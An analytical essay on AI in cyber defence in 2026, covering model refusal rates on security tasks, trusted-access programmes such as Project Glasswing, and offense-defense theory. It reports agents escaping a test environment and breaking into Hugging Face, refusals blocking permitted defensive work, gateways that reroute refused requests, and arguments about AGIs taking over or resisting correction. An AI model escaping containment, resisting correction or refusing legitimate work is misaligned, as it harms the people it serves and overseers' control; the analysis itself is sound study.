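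Campbell and colleagues did not test agents, but *Permission Denied* (2026) has some evidence from newer coding agents. Developers' safeguards stopped the agents partway through 73 trials, 70 of which failed. In 51 of the failures, the task had a known solution that the rules allowed. Not all the tasks involved security (one was protein design), and some of the 51 trials might have failed anyway.

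An agent's designer can plan for refusals. Cisco Talos, the research arm of a network equipment company, suggests a gateway that detects a refusal and sends the request to a less restricted model under the defender's control. A refusal that could otherwise end the job then only delays the work and perhaps lowers its quality.

### Current models and a real intrusion

Refusals are still common in late 2026. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 430 programs with known flaws. For each program, it asked the model to find a flaw, write a proof of concept (a small demonstration that the flaw is real), and turn the flaw into a working attack. Security experts rated how much each demonstration would help an attacker. The study counts 587 requests as safe: all 430 requests to find a flaw and the 157 requests for demonstrations rated low-risk.

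Five of the seven closed models refused every demonstration and every attack. They therefore refused at least 27% of the safe requests. The actual rates ranged from 28% for GPT-6 Astra to 62% for Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 must have refused about half of the requests that involved only finding a flaw. But in nearly all its refusals, Anthropic's system switched to an older Claude model, and the researchers stopped the test at that point. A real customer might still have got a useful answer from the older model.

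Filters run by the model's provider, including such switches, caused 99.5% of the closed models' refusals. In a smaller test of 50 programs, stating a legitimate purpose made little difference to three of five models, but Opus 5.5 then accepted fewer safe requests and GPT-5.6 Terra accepted more risky ones. Saebo and colleagues ran each test once, so small differences between models could be chance.

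The three open-weight models hardly ever refused, and they completed 62% to 68% of the safe tasks whose results the researchers could check. Opus 5.5 succeeded 78% of the time when it agreed to help. These figures cover different sets of tasks, but they suggest that a defender who turns to an open-weight model gets somewhat worse results but still benefits from AI. Removing an open-weight model's few remaining refusals may not help much more. *Abliterated, but Better?* (Zabihi and Pelaseyed, 2026) found no consistent gain on security tasks from altering models in this way.

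Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, made this switch after agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into its systems in July 2026. Its defenders wanted AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which meant submitting real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the safeguards on commercial models blocked the requests. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

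Cisco Talos writes that switching to an open-weight model delayed the response, but Hugging Face gives no figure for the delay. Hugging Face also found an advantage in the switch, because the attack data and stolen credentials never left its own systems. However, Hugging Face works with open-weight models every day, and a hospital with no suitable computers and nobody who has run such a model could lose days making the same switch.

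### AI agents on both sides

The other competition measured how well AI attacks and defends. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches of 15 minutes each on Hack The Box, a platform for practising hacking. In each match, two teams received identical Linux machines with security flaws. Each team had one agent to defend its own machine and another to attack the opponent's, and all the agents used Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent had full control of its machine, while the attacking agent knew only its target's network address.

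| Result | Teams out of 46 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker got into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender patched a flaw and kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and kept the opponent out | 7 | 15.2% |

The defenders' lead in patching was statistically significant. If the two rates were equal, a gap that large would appear by chance about 2% of the time. The lead disappeared when a defence counted as successful only if it also kept services running. Fourteen of the 25 teams that patched a flaw lost points for downtime, sometimes because an agent had changed settings unrelated to the flaw. Human operators had to redirect some agents.

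Balassone and colleagues describe the stricter results as near-parity, but 46 results are too few to establish that. Under the strictest definition, the data are consistent with anything from a defenders' lead of about 4 percentage points to an attackers' lead of 30. The first comparison is also less favourable to defenders than it looks, because patching one flaw does not make a machine safe. In the match records, attackers got into 8 of the 25 machines whose defenders had patched something, and 5 of the other 21. Some of those break-ins probably came before the patch, and flaws that are easy to patch may also be easy to exploit.

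The contest can't measure how much restrictions weaken defenders, because both sides used the same model with the same refusals. A middle-tier attacker might have an unrestricted model, people to guide it and months to prepare. A real defender has more than 15 minutes and knows its own network. The model dates from May 2025, and Balassone and colleagues built the agent software they tested and recommend it to defenders. Still, the downtime is a useful warning about removing every limit from a defender's AI. A hospital can't accept a patch that takes its patient records offline, while an attacker who crashes one machine can try another.

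### Whether to teach defensive agents to attack

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that defenders should have AI that is good at attacking. They claim that refusals and filtered training data can't stop attackers who control their own models, and that existing defensive tools find flaws but are poor at predicting which ones attackers will use. An agent that builds the attack can determine directly which flaws those are.

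Security professionals already reproduce flaws to check them. Chris Anley, chief scientist of the security company NCC Group, argues that it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026). An attacker may be unable to reach the flaw, or it may exist only in a rare configuration. Repeating the attack after a repair also shows whether the repair works. The demonstrations that five closed models refused in Saebo and colleagues' test are the first step in this work.

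Zhuo and colleagues propose better tests of AI agents, covering every stage of an attack. They also propose training agents in cyber ranges, which are isolated copies of real systems. Ranges suit trial-and-error training because an exploit either works or doesn't. The offensive agents would stay in the ranges, where all their actions would be recorded. Their discoveries would become patches, tests and training material for other agents that only detect and repair flaws. Developers could release these defensive agents widely.

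The obvious objection is that offensive skill built for defenders will also reach attackers. Somebody could steal the model, copy its abilities through distillation, or resell access to it. Zhuo and colleagues concede that keeping such skill from attackers would be even harder than training the agents. Test environments can also fail to contain agents. In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI reports that its agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in software connected to the environment.

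Saebo and colleagues measured part of this risk by giving two open-weight models working demonstrations and asking for full attacks. With the demonstrations closest to a finished attack, DeepSeek's successes rose from 15 to 26 out of 27, and MiMo, another Chinese model, went from 21 to 26. An attacker who obtained such a demonstration would benefit.

Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that attackers already have open-weight models only months behind the best, and are unlikely to rely on closed models whose developers monitor their use. This is persuasive about states with their own engineers, but less so about ransomware groups, several of which have used commercial models and put up with refusals. Closed models' safeguards probably slow some criminals down.

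The case for loosening refusals is strongest for demonstrations that give an attacker little help. In nine tests with the mildest kind, neither open-weight model turned the demonstration into a working attack, yet five closed models refused every request for one. Developers could probably let these models accept many such requests without helping attackers much. More dangerous work needs some check on who is asking, such as trusted access for vetted defenders. InternetUA reports that even verified professionals complain of getting a full answer one day and a refusal the next.

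### Waiting for human approval

Neither competition measured how much it weakens a defense to make an AI wait for a person. Waiting does harm partly because an attacker like the one in the British schools case can keep trying in the meantime.

The wait grows with the number of alerts. In the simplest model of a queue, requests for approval arrive at random at an average rate of λ an hour, and one analyst settles an average of μ an hour. The average time from request to answer, in hours, is

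1 / (μ − λ)

If an analyst can settle 12 requests an hour and receives 6, each request takes ten minutes on average, including its wait in the queue. At 11 requests an hour, the average rises to an hour. At 12 or more, the queue grows without limit. An attacker with cheap AI agents could set off alerts on purpose to slow the response to a real intrusion.

The Hugging Face case offers some indirect evidence on slow human responses. The intruder spread into several internal clusters over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day. A slow response may have given the intruder more time, but Hugging Face doesn't say how much damage a faster one would have prevented. It also doesn't say that a rule requiring approval caused any delay.

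Having a person approve each change might also have prevented some of the downtime that 14 of the 25 patching teams suffered on Hack The Box, though the wait might have let more attackers in. Whether approval is worthwhile therefore depends on which is worse for the defender, an hour offline or an hour with an intruder inside.

### The ban on hacking back

The agents on Hack The Box attacked the machines their opponents were defending, not the computers their opponents attacked from, so the contest did not test the value of hacking back. Any benefit from hacking back would usually come after the attacker had got in, and breaking into a criminal's server to delete stolen files does little good if the criminal has another copy.

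Information might be worth more, because a company allowed to break into a server like the one that exposed the INC and Gentlemen affiliates might be able to warn the next victims. Disruption looks less promising. The police takedown of LockBit hurt the group but left its affiliates free to join others, and a private company would probably achieve less because it lacks police powers and international partners.

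Hacking back can also hit the wrong target. The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked from short-lived computing environments and ran part of their control system on public services. When Hugging Face first disclosed the attack, it did not know which model was behind it. If it had attacked the machines it could see, it might have disrupted services that other people used or damaged evidence that later helped explain the attack.

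## Giving defenders the strongest models first: Project Glasswing and later programmes

A developer that can't tell from a request whether the user is a defender can choose the defenders in advance. This approach, called trusted access, gives vetted organisations a stronger or less restricted model than the public gets. The best-documented programme began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public because of its hacking capabilities. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could repair their software before attackers had anything as good.

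### Who got Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports widely used free software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries joined from 2 June, once they had met the company's security requirements. They included power, water, healthcare and communications providers, of which the first group had few. Anthropic wanted partners whose failure would harm many others. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

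### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

By 22 May the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated as high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's progress update *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Outsiders can't check most of the partners' results yet, because Anthropic won't publish details until users have installed the fixes.

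The results for open-source software, whose code anyone can read, are easier to judge. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 such projects and hired six security firms to check the findings. The table shows the progress made by 22 May.

| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws |
| --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real flaws of any severity | 1,587 |
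| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

(The 530 include some flaws that nobody had checked, because certain maintainers asked to see the raw findings.)

About nine in ten of the checked flaws were real, so the main problem was maintainers' limited time rather than false alarms. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, were already sorting through a flood of poor bug reports written by AI, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, but if that average covers only finished fixes, it leaves out the slowest ones.

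The 14% fixed by late May makes the programme look worse than it was. Anthropic gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw, and most of that time had not yet passed. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it.

Companies that repaired their own code moved faster. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Opus 4.7, a weaker model already generally available. Anthropic doesn't say how serious those flaws were, but the comparison suggests that having staff who can change the code matters at least as much as the strongest model.

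### How big the jump was

Anthropic had an interest in making its model sound impressive. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and treated finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills.

The evidence for a jump in exploiting flaws is strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's testers at AISI, also reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Only one of the tests in Epoch AI's index is explicitly about defence, so the index mostly measures abilities an attacker would want.

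It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for far more searching than usual, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The least favourable case for Anthropic is curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program that other AI tools had reportedly already scanned. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did noticeably better than the earlier tools.

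Epoch AI concluded that the benefit to people searching for flaws probably comes more from fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. This helps when human checkers are scarce.

If this is right, withholding the model hurt most defenders less than it hurt attackers. An excluded company could still find many of its flaws with a public model, while an attacker couldn't use the skill that had improved most, building exploits. Finding flaws and building exploits aren't fully separable, though. Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms partly because it could confirm that a flaw was real by building an exploit for it.

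### Fable 5 and the programmes that followed

On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model. It said again on 2 June that it had not yet developed them, and one week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public.

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic reserved for vetted users. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Fable 5 uses classifiers (programs that screen requests) to send flagged questions about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, whereas Mythos 5 answers its vetted users' hacking questions itself.

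Anthropic says this happens in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. Most people never ask about exploits, so the rate is bound to be much higher for a hospital engineer testing a server, as the refusal tests with later Claude models suggest. Anthropic concedes the safeguards catch some harmless requests. Still, a weaker answer is usually more useful than a refusal, especially to an AI agent that would otherwise stop halfway through a job.

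The arrangement soon broke down. The US order that blocked foreign access to both models in June also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. To comply, Anthropic switched the models off for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

A group of American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, according to *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (Mitchell, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Vetted defenders presumably kept the older Mythos Preview throughout, since the order did not affect Anthropic's other models. But defenders who rely on trusted access evidently depend on a government's decisions as well as a company's.

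OpenAI has made similar arrangements. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first. On 1 September OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that the company planned to release the model broadly but initially limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. Anthropic also has a Cyber Verification Program, which lifts some safeguards for security professionals who show that their work is legitimate. This is closer to what a small security firm needs, because applicants don't have to maintain software that millions of people use.

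### Who is left out

Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. Project Glasswing had about 200 members after its June expansion, at most one in a thousand of those who will need the tools.

A regional hospital is unlikely to qualify, since an attack on it would not affect 100 million people. It benefits indirectly when its suppliers repair their products, but only after someone at the hospital tests and installs the updates. The number of updates is also growing, and one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. Suppliers' patches also won't remove a default password that the hospital forgot to change.

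In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in a letter that organisations had only months to prepare, and named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely victims (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Some healthcare and water organisations had joined Glasswing by then, but thousands of others had not.

Poorer states have a further problem because Microsoft's repairs protect a finance ministry's Windows computers but not a tax system that a small local company wrote. Most countries also had no organisation in the June expansion.

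Critics can reasonably object that selective release favours large companies. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the American think tank IAPS, describes Glasswing as limiting the model to "a few major technology companies". That leaves out a bank, a nonprofit and the more than 40 other organisations in the April launch, though most of the named launch partners were large technology companies. The objection is fairly weak where partners repair software that everyone uses, because their customers get the fixes too. It is stronger where the benefit stays with the partner, as when one partner bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. A smaller bank without access lacks that help, and a thief who fails at one bank can try another. Some partners also sell security products, so early access may give them an advantage over their competitors.

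Letting everyone in would give criminals more passwords to steal, and a thief who got into a water company's account could use the model without the safeguards that limit its use for hacking. A national security agency or a vetted firm could reduce this risk by running the model for small organisations and giving them only the results.

### What happened to attacks in 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) has the best public figures for judging whether the head start helped. It appeared on 30 September and covers January to August.

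*AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that people disclosed 5,045 flaws in January and 10,740 in August. Doubling in seven months is much faster than the earlier growth in submissions to the US government's flaw database, which rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, or about 30% a year. Mythos Preview can't be the whole explanation, because people were also using many other AI tools to search for flaws.

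Attackers exploited more flaws too. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in eight months, about 18 a month, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or about 10.5 a month (Greig, 2026). The 141 are only about 0.2% of the flaws disclosed, so finding a flaw rarely leads to an attack.

Most of the increase came from flaws that already had a fix. Attackers exploited about eight zero-days a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026. The remaining exploited flaws, which already had patches, rose from roughly two and a half to seven a month. August was unusual, with 22 zero-days. Without it, the 2026 zero-day average would be between nine and ten a month.

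These numbers are compatible with defenders having gained a useful head start. If they had gained nothing, one might expect attackers with better AI to have found many more zero-days by the summer, but they had not done so until August. However, Google's figures don't compare Glasswing partners' software with everyone else's, and nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without the programme. The rise in August might be temporary or the start of a trend.

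### When the fix shows attackers the flaw

The growth in attacks on patched flaws supports another objection to searching for flaws on this scale. A fix changes the code where the flaw was, so an attacker can compare the old and new versions, work out what the flaw was, and attack anyone who hasn't updated.

Criminals have now automated the process of turning security patches into exploits. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, covers a system called exploit_agent, which investigators found on an exposed server. Riley's *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (2026) reports that the system repeatedly compared popular web applications before and after each patch. When it identified a likely flaw, it used several language models to write an exploit and then ran it with no person involved. The server also held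 victims' data. The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education sites.

Google had reported only two months earlier that it knew of no fully autonomous attack system in use against real targets. The operators spoke Russian, and their tools gave up stealth for speed (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). This makes such systems easier to detect for now, if the victim has someone watching.

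Two other cases show how little time defenders may have. An AI research agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more followed within a week. In late August, attackers used two zero-days in PaperCut's print servers. After the disclosure, security researchers used language models to write working exploits in less than a day. A wider campaign, probably using AI-written exploits, began on the fourth day and hit hundreds of organisations.

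It is hard to say how much faster this is than before. Attacks in 2025 already began an average of seven days before the patch, according to Analytics Drift's *AI Made Cyberattacks Faster Than Patches. Mandiant’s Data Proves It*. That average includes zero-days, so it doesn't show how quickly attackers turned patches into exploits.

Hiding the fixes would not solve the problem, because others could still find the flaws and open-source maintainers can't change their code in secret. Anthropic's policy allows a delay of about 45 days between a patch and the written description of the flaw, but this helps little against a system that reads the code itself.

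A published fix therefore protects people who install it within days, but it can leave those who take longer worse off than if nobody had found the flaw. The best help for them is automatic updating or a supplier that runs and updates the software for them, neither of which requires an AI that can hack.

### How long the head start lasts

A head start begins when defenders get a model and ends when attackers get an equal one. Call its length H. A flaw is closed in time on a particular machine if

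f + r + i < H

where f is the time taken to find and confirm the flaw, r is the time taken to write a fix, and i is the time until the machine's owner installs it. Suppose a partner confirms a flaw after three months, fixes it in two weeks, and a hospital installs the fix four months later. The total is seven and a half months. The hospital is safe if the head start lasts ten months but not if it lasts seven.

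Because a fix reveals the flaw it repairs, the owner must also install it before an attacker can turn it into an exploit, which may take four days or less. The hospital in the example fails this second condition whatever the value of H.

The length of the head start depends on which attackers one has in mind. The estimates below all count from 7 April 2026.

| What would end the head start | When | Length |
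| --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers find a reliable way around Fable 5's safeguards | From 9 June 2026 | Two months or more |
| Other leading developers catch up, if progress follows Epoch AI's trend | About November 2026 | Seven months (range 3 to 13) |
| Other companies release equal models, on Anthropic's forecast of 2 June | December 2026 to June 2027 | Eight to 14 months |
| Open-weight models catch up, if they trail that trend by three months | About February 2027 | Ten months (range 6 to 16) |

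OpenAI probably caught up sooner than the second and third rows imply. Its Astra model reached the "critical" level less than five months after 7 April, although that is OpenAI's own threshold and not a comparison with Mythos Preview. OpenAI also restricted Astra's strongest hacking abilities, so its catching up did not give criminals an equally capable model.

The last row matters most for an attacker who wants no refusals and no monitoring. It adds Mythos Preview's seven-month lead to the three-month lag that Epoch AI estimated for open-weight models in 2025, giving ten months. This is a rough guess and could be too long. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since April, and the best open-weight models are only some months behind those. Anyone who stole the weights or a partner's login could also end the head start at any time.

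Attackers also didn't need to wait for a model as good as Mythos Preview. HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors* reports that in May Google detected what it believed was the first zero-day exploit attackers had developed with AI. The exploit got past two-factor authentication, and Google thinks finding it early may have prevented mass attacks. The defenders' advantage therefore shrinks gradually, and some of it was gone within weeks.

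Ten months is a short time for this much work. If 62% of Mythos Preview's serious open-source findings are correct, as the checks suggest, there are about 3,900 to fix. Maintainers had fixed 75 in total by 22 May. To finish by early February 2027, they would have had to fix about 450 a month from then on. Users would then still have to install the fixes.

### Cryptography

Anthropic and OpenAI went further in December 2026 and withheld details of the flaws as well as the models. In a joint statement on 5 December, they announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose. They named no algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect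 the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics.

Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Publishing the attacks was safe because neither affected any system in use.

Secrecy is more likely to work here than with ordinary software flaws. A patch shows where the flaw was, but an organisation that switches to a post-quantum standard replaces the old mathematics entirely, so an attacker who studies the new code learns nothing about the weakness. However, the announcement reveals that there is a weakness to find, and the companies point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research.

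The secrecy also makes it hard for other defenders to judge their risk. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) reports that on 2 December the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, while a joint statement from three agencies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat. The newsletter objects that two companies and the officials they consult now hold private knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails. A smaller country has to take their word about the risk and trust that American spies, who would benefit from reading its messages, won't use what they have learned.

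The objection is serious, but publishing the methods would help every attacker at once, and most organisations need years to replace their cryptography. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reads the statement as a strong sign that no catastrophe is imminent. The discoveries came from unreleased models, so a criminal group or a smaller state would probably need longer to repeat them than to match a model already on sale. Nobody outside the companies can estimate how long, because the companies have not said exactly when they made the discoveries.

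Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. A hospital that takes those extra years will depend on nobody else finding the weaknesses in the meantime.

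## Comparing the cases: where restricted defenders stop holding

Whether restricted defenders hold depends on the case and often on the victim, since an attacker who fails against Apple's newest phones can still succeed against a hospital. The table compares the cases on four questions.

| Case | Whom the defence protected | What attackers got anyway | Did limits on the defenders' AI matter? | What it took to win |
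| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NSO against Apple and WhatsApp | Almost everyone whom no government would pay to watch | Data from up to tens of thousands of phones | Probably little, since the companies own the code | A few million dollars and a chosen target |
| Coruna | People who installed updates | Data and cryptocurrency from people with old software | No, for flaws Apple had already fixed | Second-hand exploits |
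| Ransomware groups | Mostly organisations with prompt patching and strong logins | Files and ransoms | Little at the point of entry, perhaps more afterwards | Against careless victims, one person with an AI agent |
| Cartels and scam syndicates | Few of the people they targeted | Information that cost witnesses their lives, and tens of billions of dollars | Hardly | A hired hacker, or thousands of coerced workers |
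| North Korea against exchanges | Bybit's customers, whose losses the company covered | $1.5 billion from Bybit and $6.3 billion from Binance | Probably not at Bybit, possibly at Binance | Months of preparation and many failed attempts |
| OpenAI's escaped agents against Hugging Face | Hard to tell | Credentials and access to several internal clusters | Yes, refusals forced a change of model | AI agents and an unknown flaw |
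| Software repaired under Project Glasswing | Users who install fixes quickly | Unknown | Less for finding flaws than for building exploits to check them | Against slow updaters, a tool that turns patches into exploits |

The column on AI limits is the least certain, because nobody can compare the same attack with and without the limits. To outsiders, a company that gave up on AI after too many refusals would look like any other careless victim. Hugging Face is the only defender in the table that reported refusals during an attack, and its attackers were not middle-tier.

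Still, most of the attackers got in by routes that a restricted AI could have helped to close. Restrictions need not stop a model from checking for reused passwords, missing updates or a payment request that doesn't match the web page. This fits with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that AI has so far mostly made existing kinds of attack faster or larger. The report leaves open whether AI benefits attackers or defenders more, and says the answer depends partly on who gets access to which models.

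### Byrnes's argument that good AI would lose

The pessimistic argument concerns much stronger AI than any in the table. Byrnes concluded in 2022 that in many scenarios, well-behaved AGIs (artificial general intelligences, roughly AIs that can do any mental work a person can) would fail to protect the world from AGIs that had escaped control.

His argument begins with an imbalance between attack and defence. An attacker picks the time and the weak point, while a defender has to cover everything. Balassone and colleagues summarise how other researchers have applied this to today's AI, where an attacker needs only one working exploit and can easily rerun a failed attempt, but a defender must fix every flaw without breaking the service. The essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* reaches similar conclusions and argues that, in physical attacks, it is harder to stop an explosion than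 to set one off by surprise.

Defenders could try to cancel this advantage by giving their AI more freedom, for example to act on other people's computers without waiting for approval. Byrnes thinks people would not trust even good AGIs enough to allow this. That caution is reasonable, since nobody can be sure in advance that an AGI is good, and a bad one with those powers would be the disaster the powers were meant to prevent.

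He also thinks good AGIs would be short of resources, and that responsible people would be reluctant to use them aggressively. The surest protection is to stop anyone from building a dangerous AGI, which could mean sabotaging a laboratory or seizing computers in another country. A company that did this would be breaking the law, and a government might start a war, but these concerns don't restrain the attacker.

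Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. The remaining options are extreme. Governments could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI, defend themselves with friendly AGIs that people cannot correct or switch off, or build an enormous defence system after a first catastrophe. He thinks none of these is likely to happen, and that they could end in disaster unless people carried them out perfectly. If he is right, a minimally aligned AI would lose because of the same willingness to accept correction that makes it safe to use.

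Some of this matches what happened in 2026. A US order led Anthropic to switch off its two strongest models for every customer in June, which is roughly what Byrnes means by a lack of trust. The American programme for hacking foreign criminals requires written approval for each operation. But defenders also worked around this lack of trust by vetting the people who use a strong model instead of giving the model more freedom. And hacking back would have prevented few of the losses in the table.

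The evidence that attackers have an advantage is mixed. One Rhysida affiliate scanned hundreds of thousands of addresses for a flaw without a confirmed hit, and NSO had to spend more than $8 million a year on research to keep breaking into WhatsApp.

The most important difference between the cases is whether a single successful attack would be decisive. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes Byrnes as concerned with all-out attacks by misaligned AGIs before anyone has strengthened the world's defences, and above all with attempts to start a nuclear war. A ransomware gang needs its victims to survive and pay, and even Bybit stayed open after its loss. Defenders who survive can repair the damage and learn from it, so Byrnes's argument applies poorly to extortion and theft, but better to a smaller state or well-funded cult that might use AI to make a pathogen.

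The essay's own scenario is closer to a middle-tier adversary, because the danger comes from an AGI's owner. It assumes that AGIs reliably obey their owners and that more and more people acquire them, until one owner orders an AGI to hide, improve itself and take over. One commenter objected that only biotechnology favours attackers so heavily. Another saw a contradiction in assuming both that the first AGI would struggle to stop its rivals and that whoever attacks first wins. Both assumptions could hold, since a first strike might be very hard to carry out and still be decisive, but the tension between them makes the scenario less likely than it first appears.

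### Whether larger resources make up for the limits

Optimists reply that defenders far outnumber attackers and have far more money. Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, told The Hub before a 2023 debate that people have had countermeasures against bad actors for as long as they have had technology. He expects good people with powerful AI to stop bad people with powerful AI. Byrnes objected in *Munk AI debate confusions and possible cruxes* that this fails if nobody knows how to make a powerful AI good.

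That objection carries less weight for a restricted defender, because the defender's makers have already accepted that they can't fully trust the AI and have limited it. Whether many limited AIs can beat a few unlimited ones depends partly on how many each side has. If restrictions make a defender half as productive, it needs twice the resources to do the same work. Apple could easily spend twice as much as NSO, but a school with one part-time technician could not spend twice as much as a ransomware gang.

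Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gives the most detailed version of the optimistic argument in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He was replying to a scenario in which a superhuman AI kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases in 2030. He objects that the scenario gives one AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories, the second strongest should be able to fit buildings with air filters and virus sensors.

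Buterin guesses that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, immediate detection of infections by three, and a modest boost to people's immune systems by one and a half, for a combined factor of 18. He thinks this would stop every known airborne disease from spreading, though measles would be borderline because one case infects about 12 to 18 people in a population without immunity. An engineered disease could be worse than measles. But installing air filters doesn't require an AI that can design pathogens, so the restrictions would weaken this defence very little.

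Buterin also expects software to favour defenders eventually, because developers will use AI to find the flaws in their code before they release it. *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, similarly predicts more danger in the short term, then an advantage for defenders who have AI. But Buterin thinks defence becomes unrealistic if one actor gets far ahead and nobody else keeps up. Few middle-tier adversaries could get that far ahead by themselves, though one that stole an unreleased model might for a few months.

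A more immediate problem with the argument from resources is that most of the resources belong to someone other than the victim. Apple's billions, for example, don't get updates installed on a hospital's server. *The dual-use gap* points out that a leading AI laboratory can hire incident responders and build its own monitoring, and raises the concern that AI will make attacks worse faster than anyone can distribute the defences. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* describes the same bottleneck that Project Glasswing faces in checking flaws, fixing them and installing the patches.

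This also affects how much defenders would gain from looser rules. CEPA's *Cybersecurity Let's Not Tie Defenders' Hands* warns that hasty regulation could delay defenders' access to the best models. The warning is fair for a company that repairs its own software. But a hospital that takes four months to install a finished patch would save only a small part of that time with a better model, unless the model also helped with testing and installation.

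### Attack first, defence later

Both views may be right about different periods. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, find that in both ground invasions and hacking, more investment by attackers and defenders helps attackers first and defenders later. Murphy and Stone borrowed this pattern. It arises because attackers can exploit the gaps in a partial defense. If a wall covers half a border, for example, they can walk around it, so doubling its length much more than doubles its value.

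They model software flaws in a similar way. A system contains N flaws. The attacker makes enough effort to find A of them and the defender enough to find D, each at random. A flaw is a zero-day if the attacker finds it and the defender doesn't, so the expected number of zero-days is

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first part of the formula is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share the defender has missed. The table applies it to a system with 100 flaws. The last column adds an assumption that is not in the paper, that restrictions halve the defender's effort.

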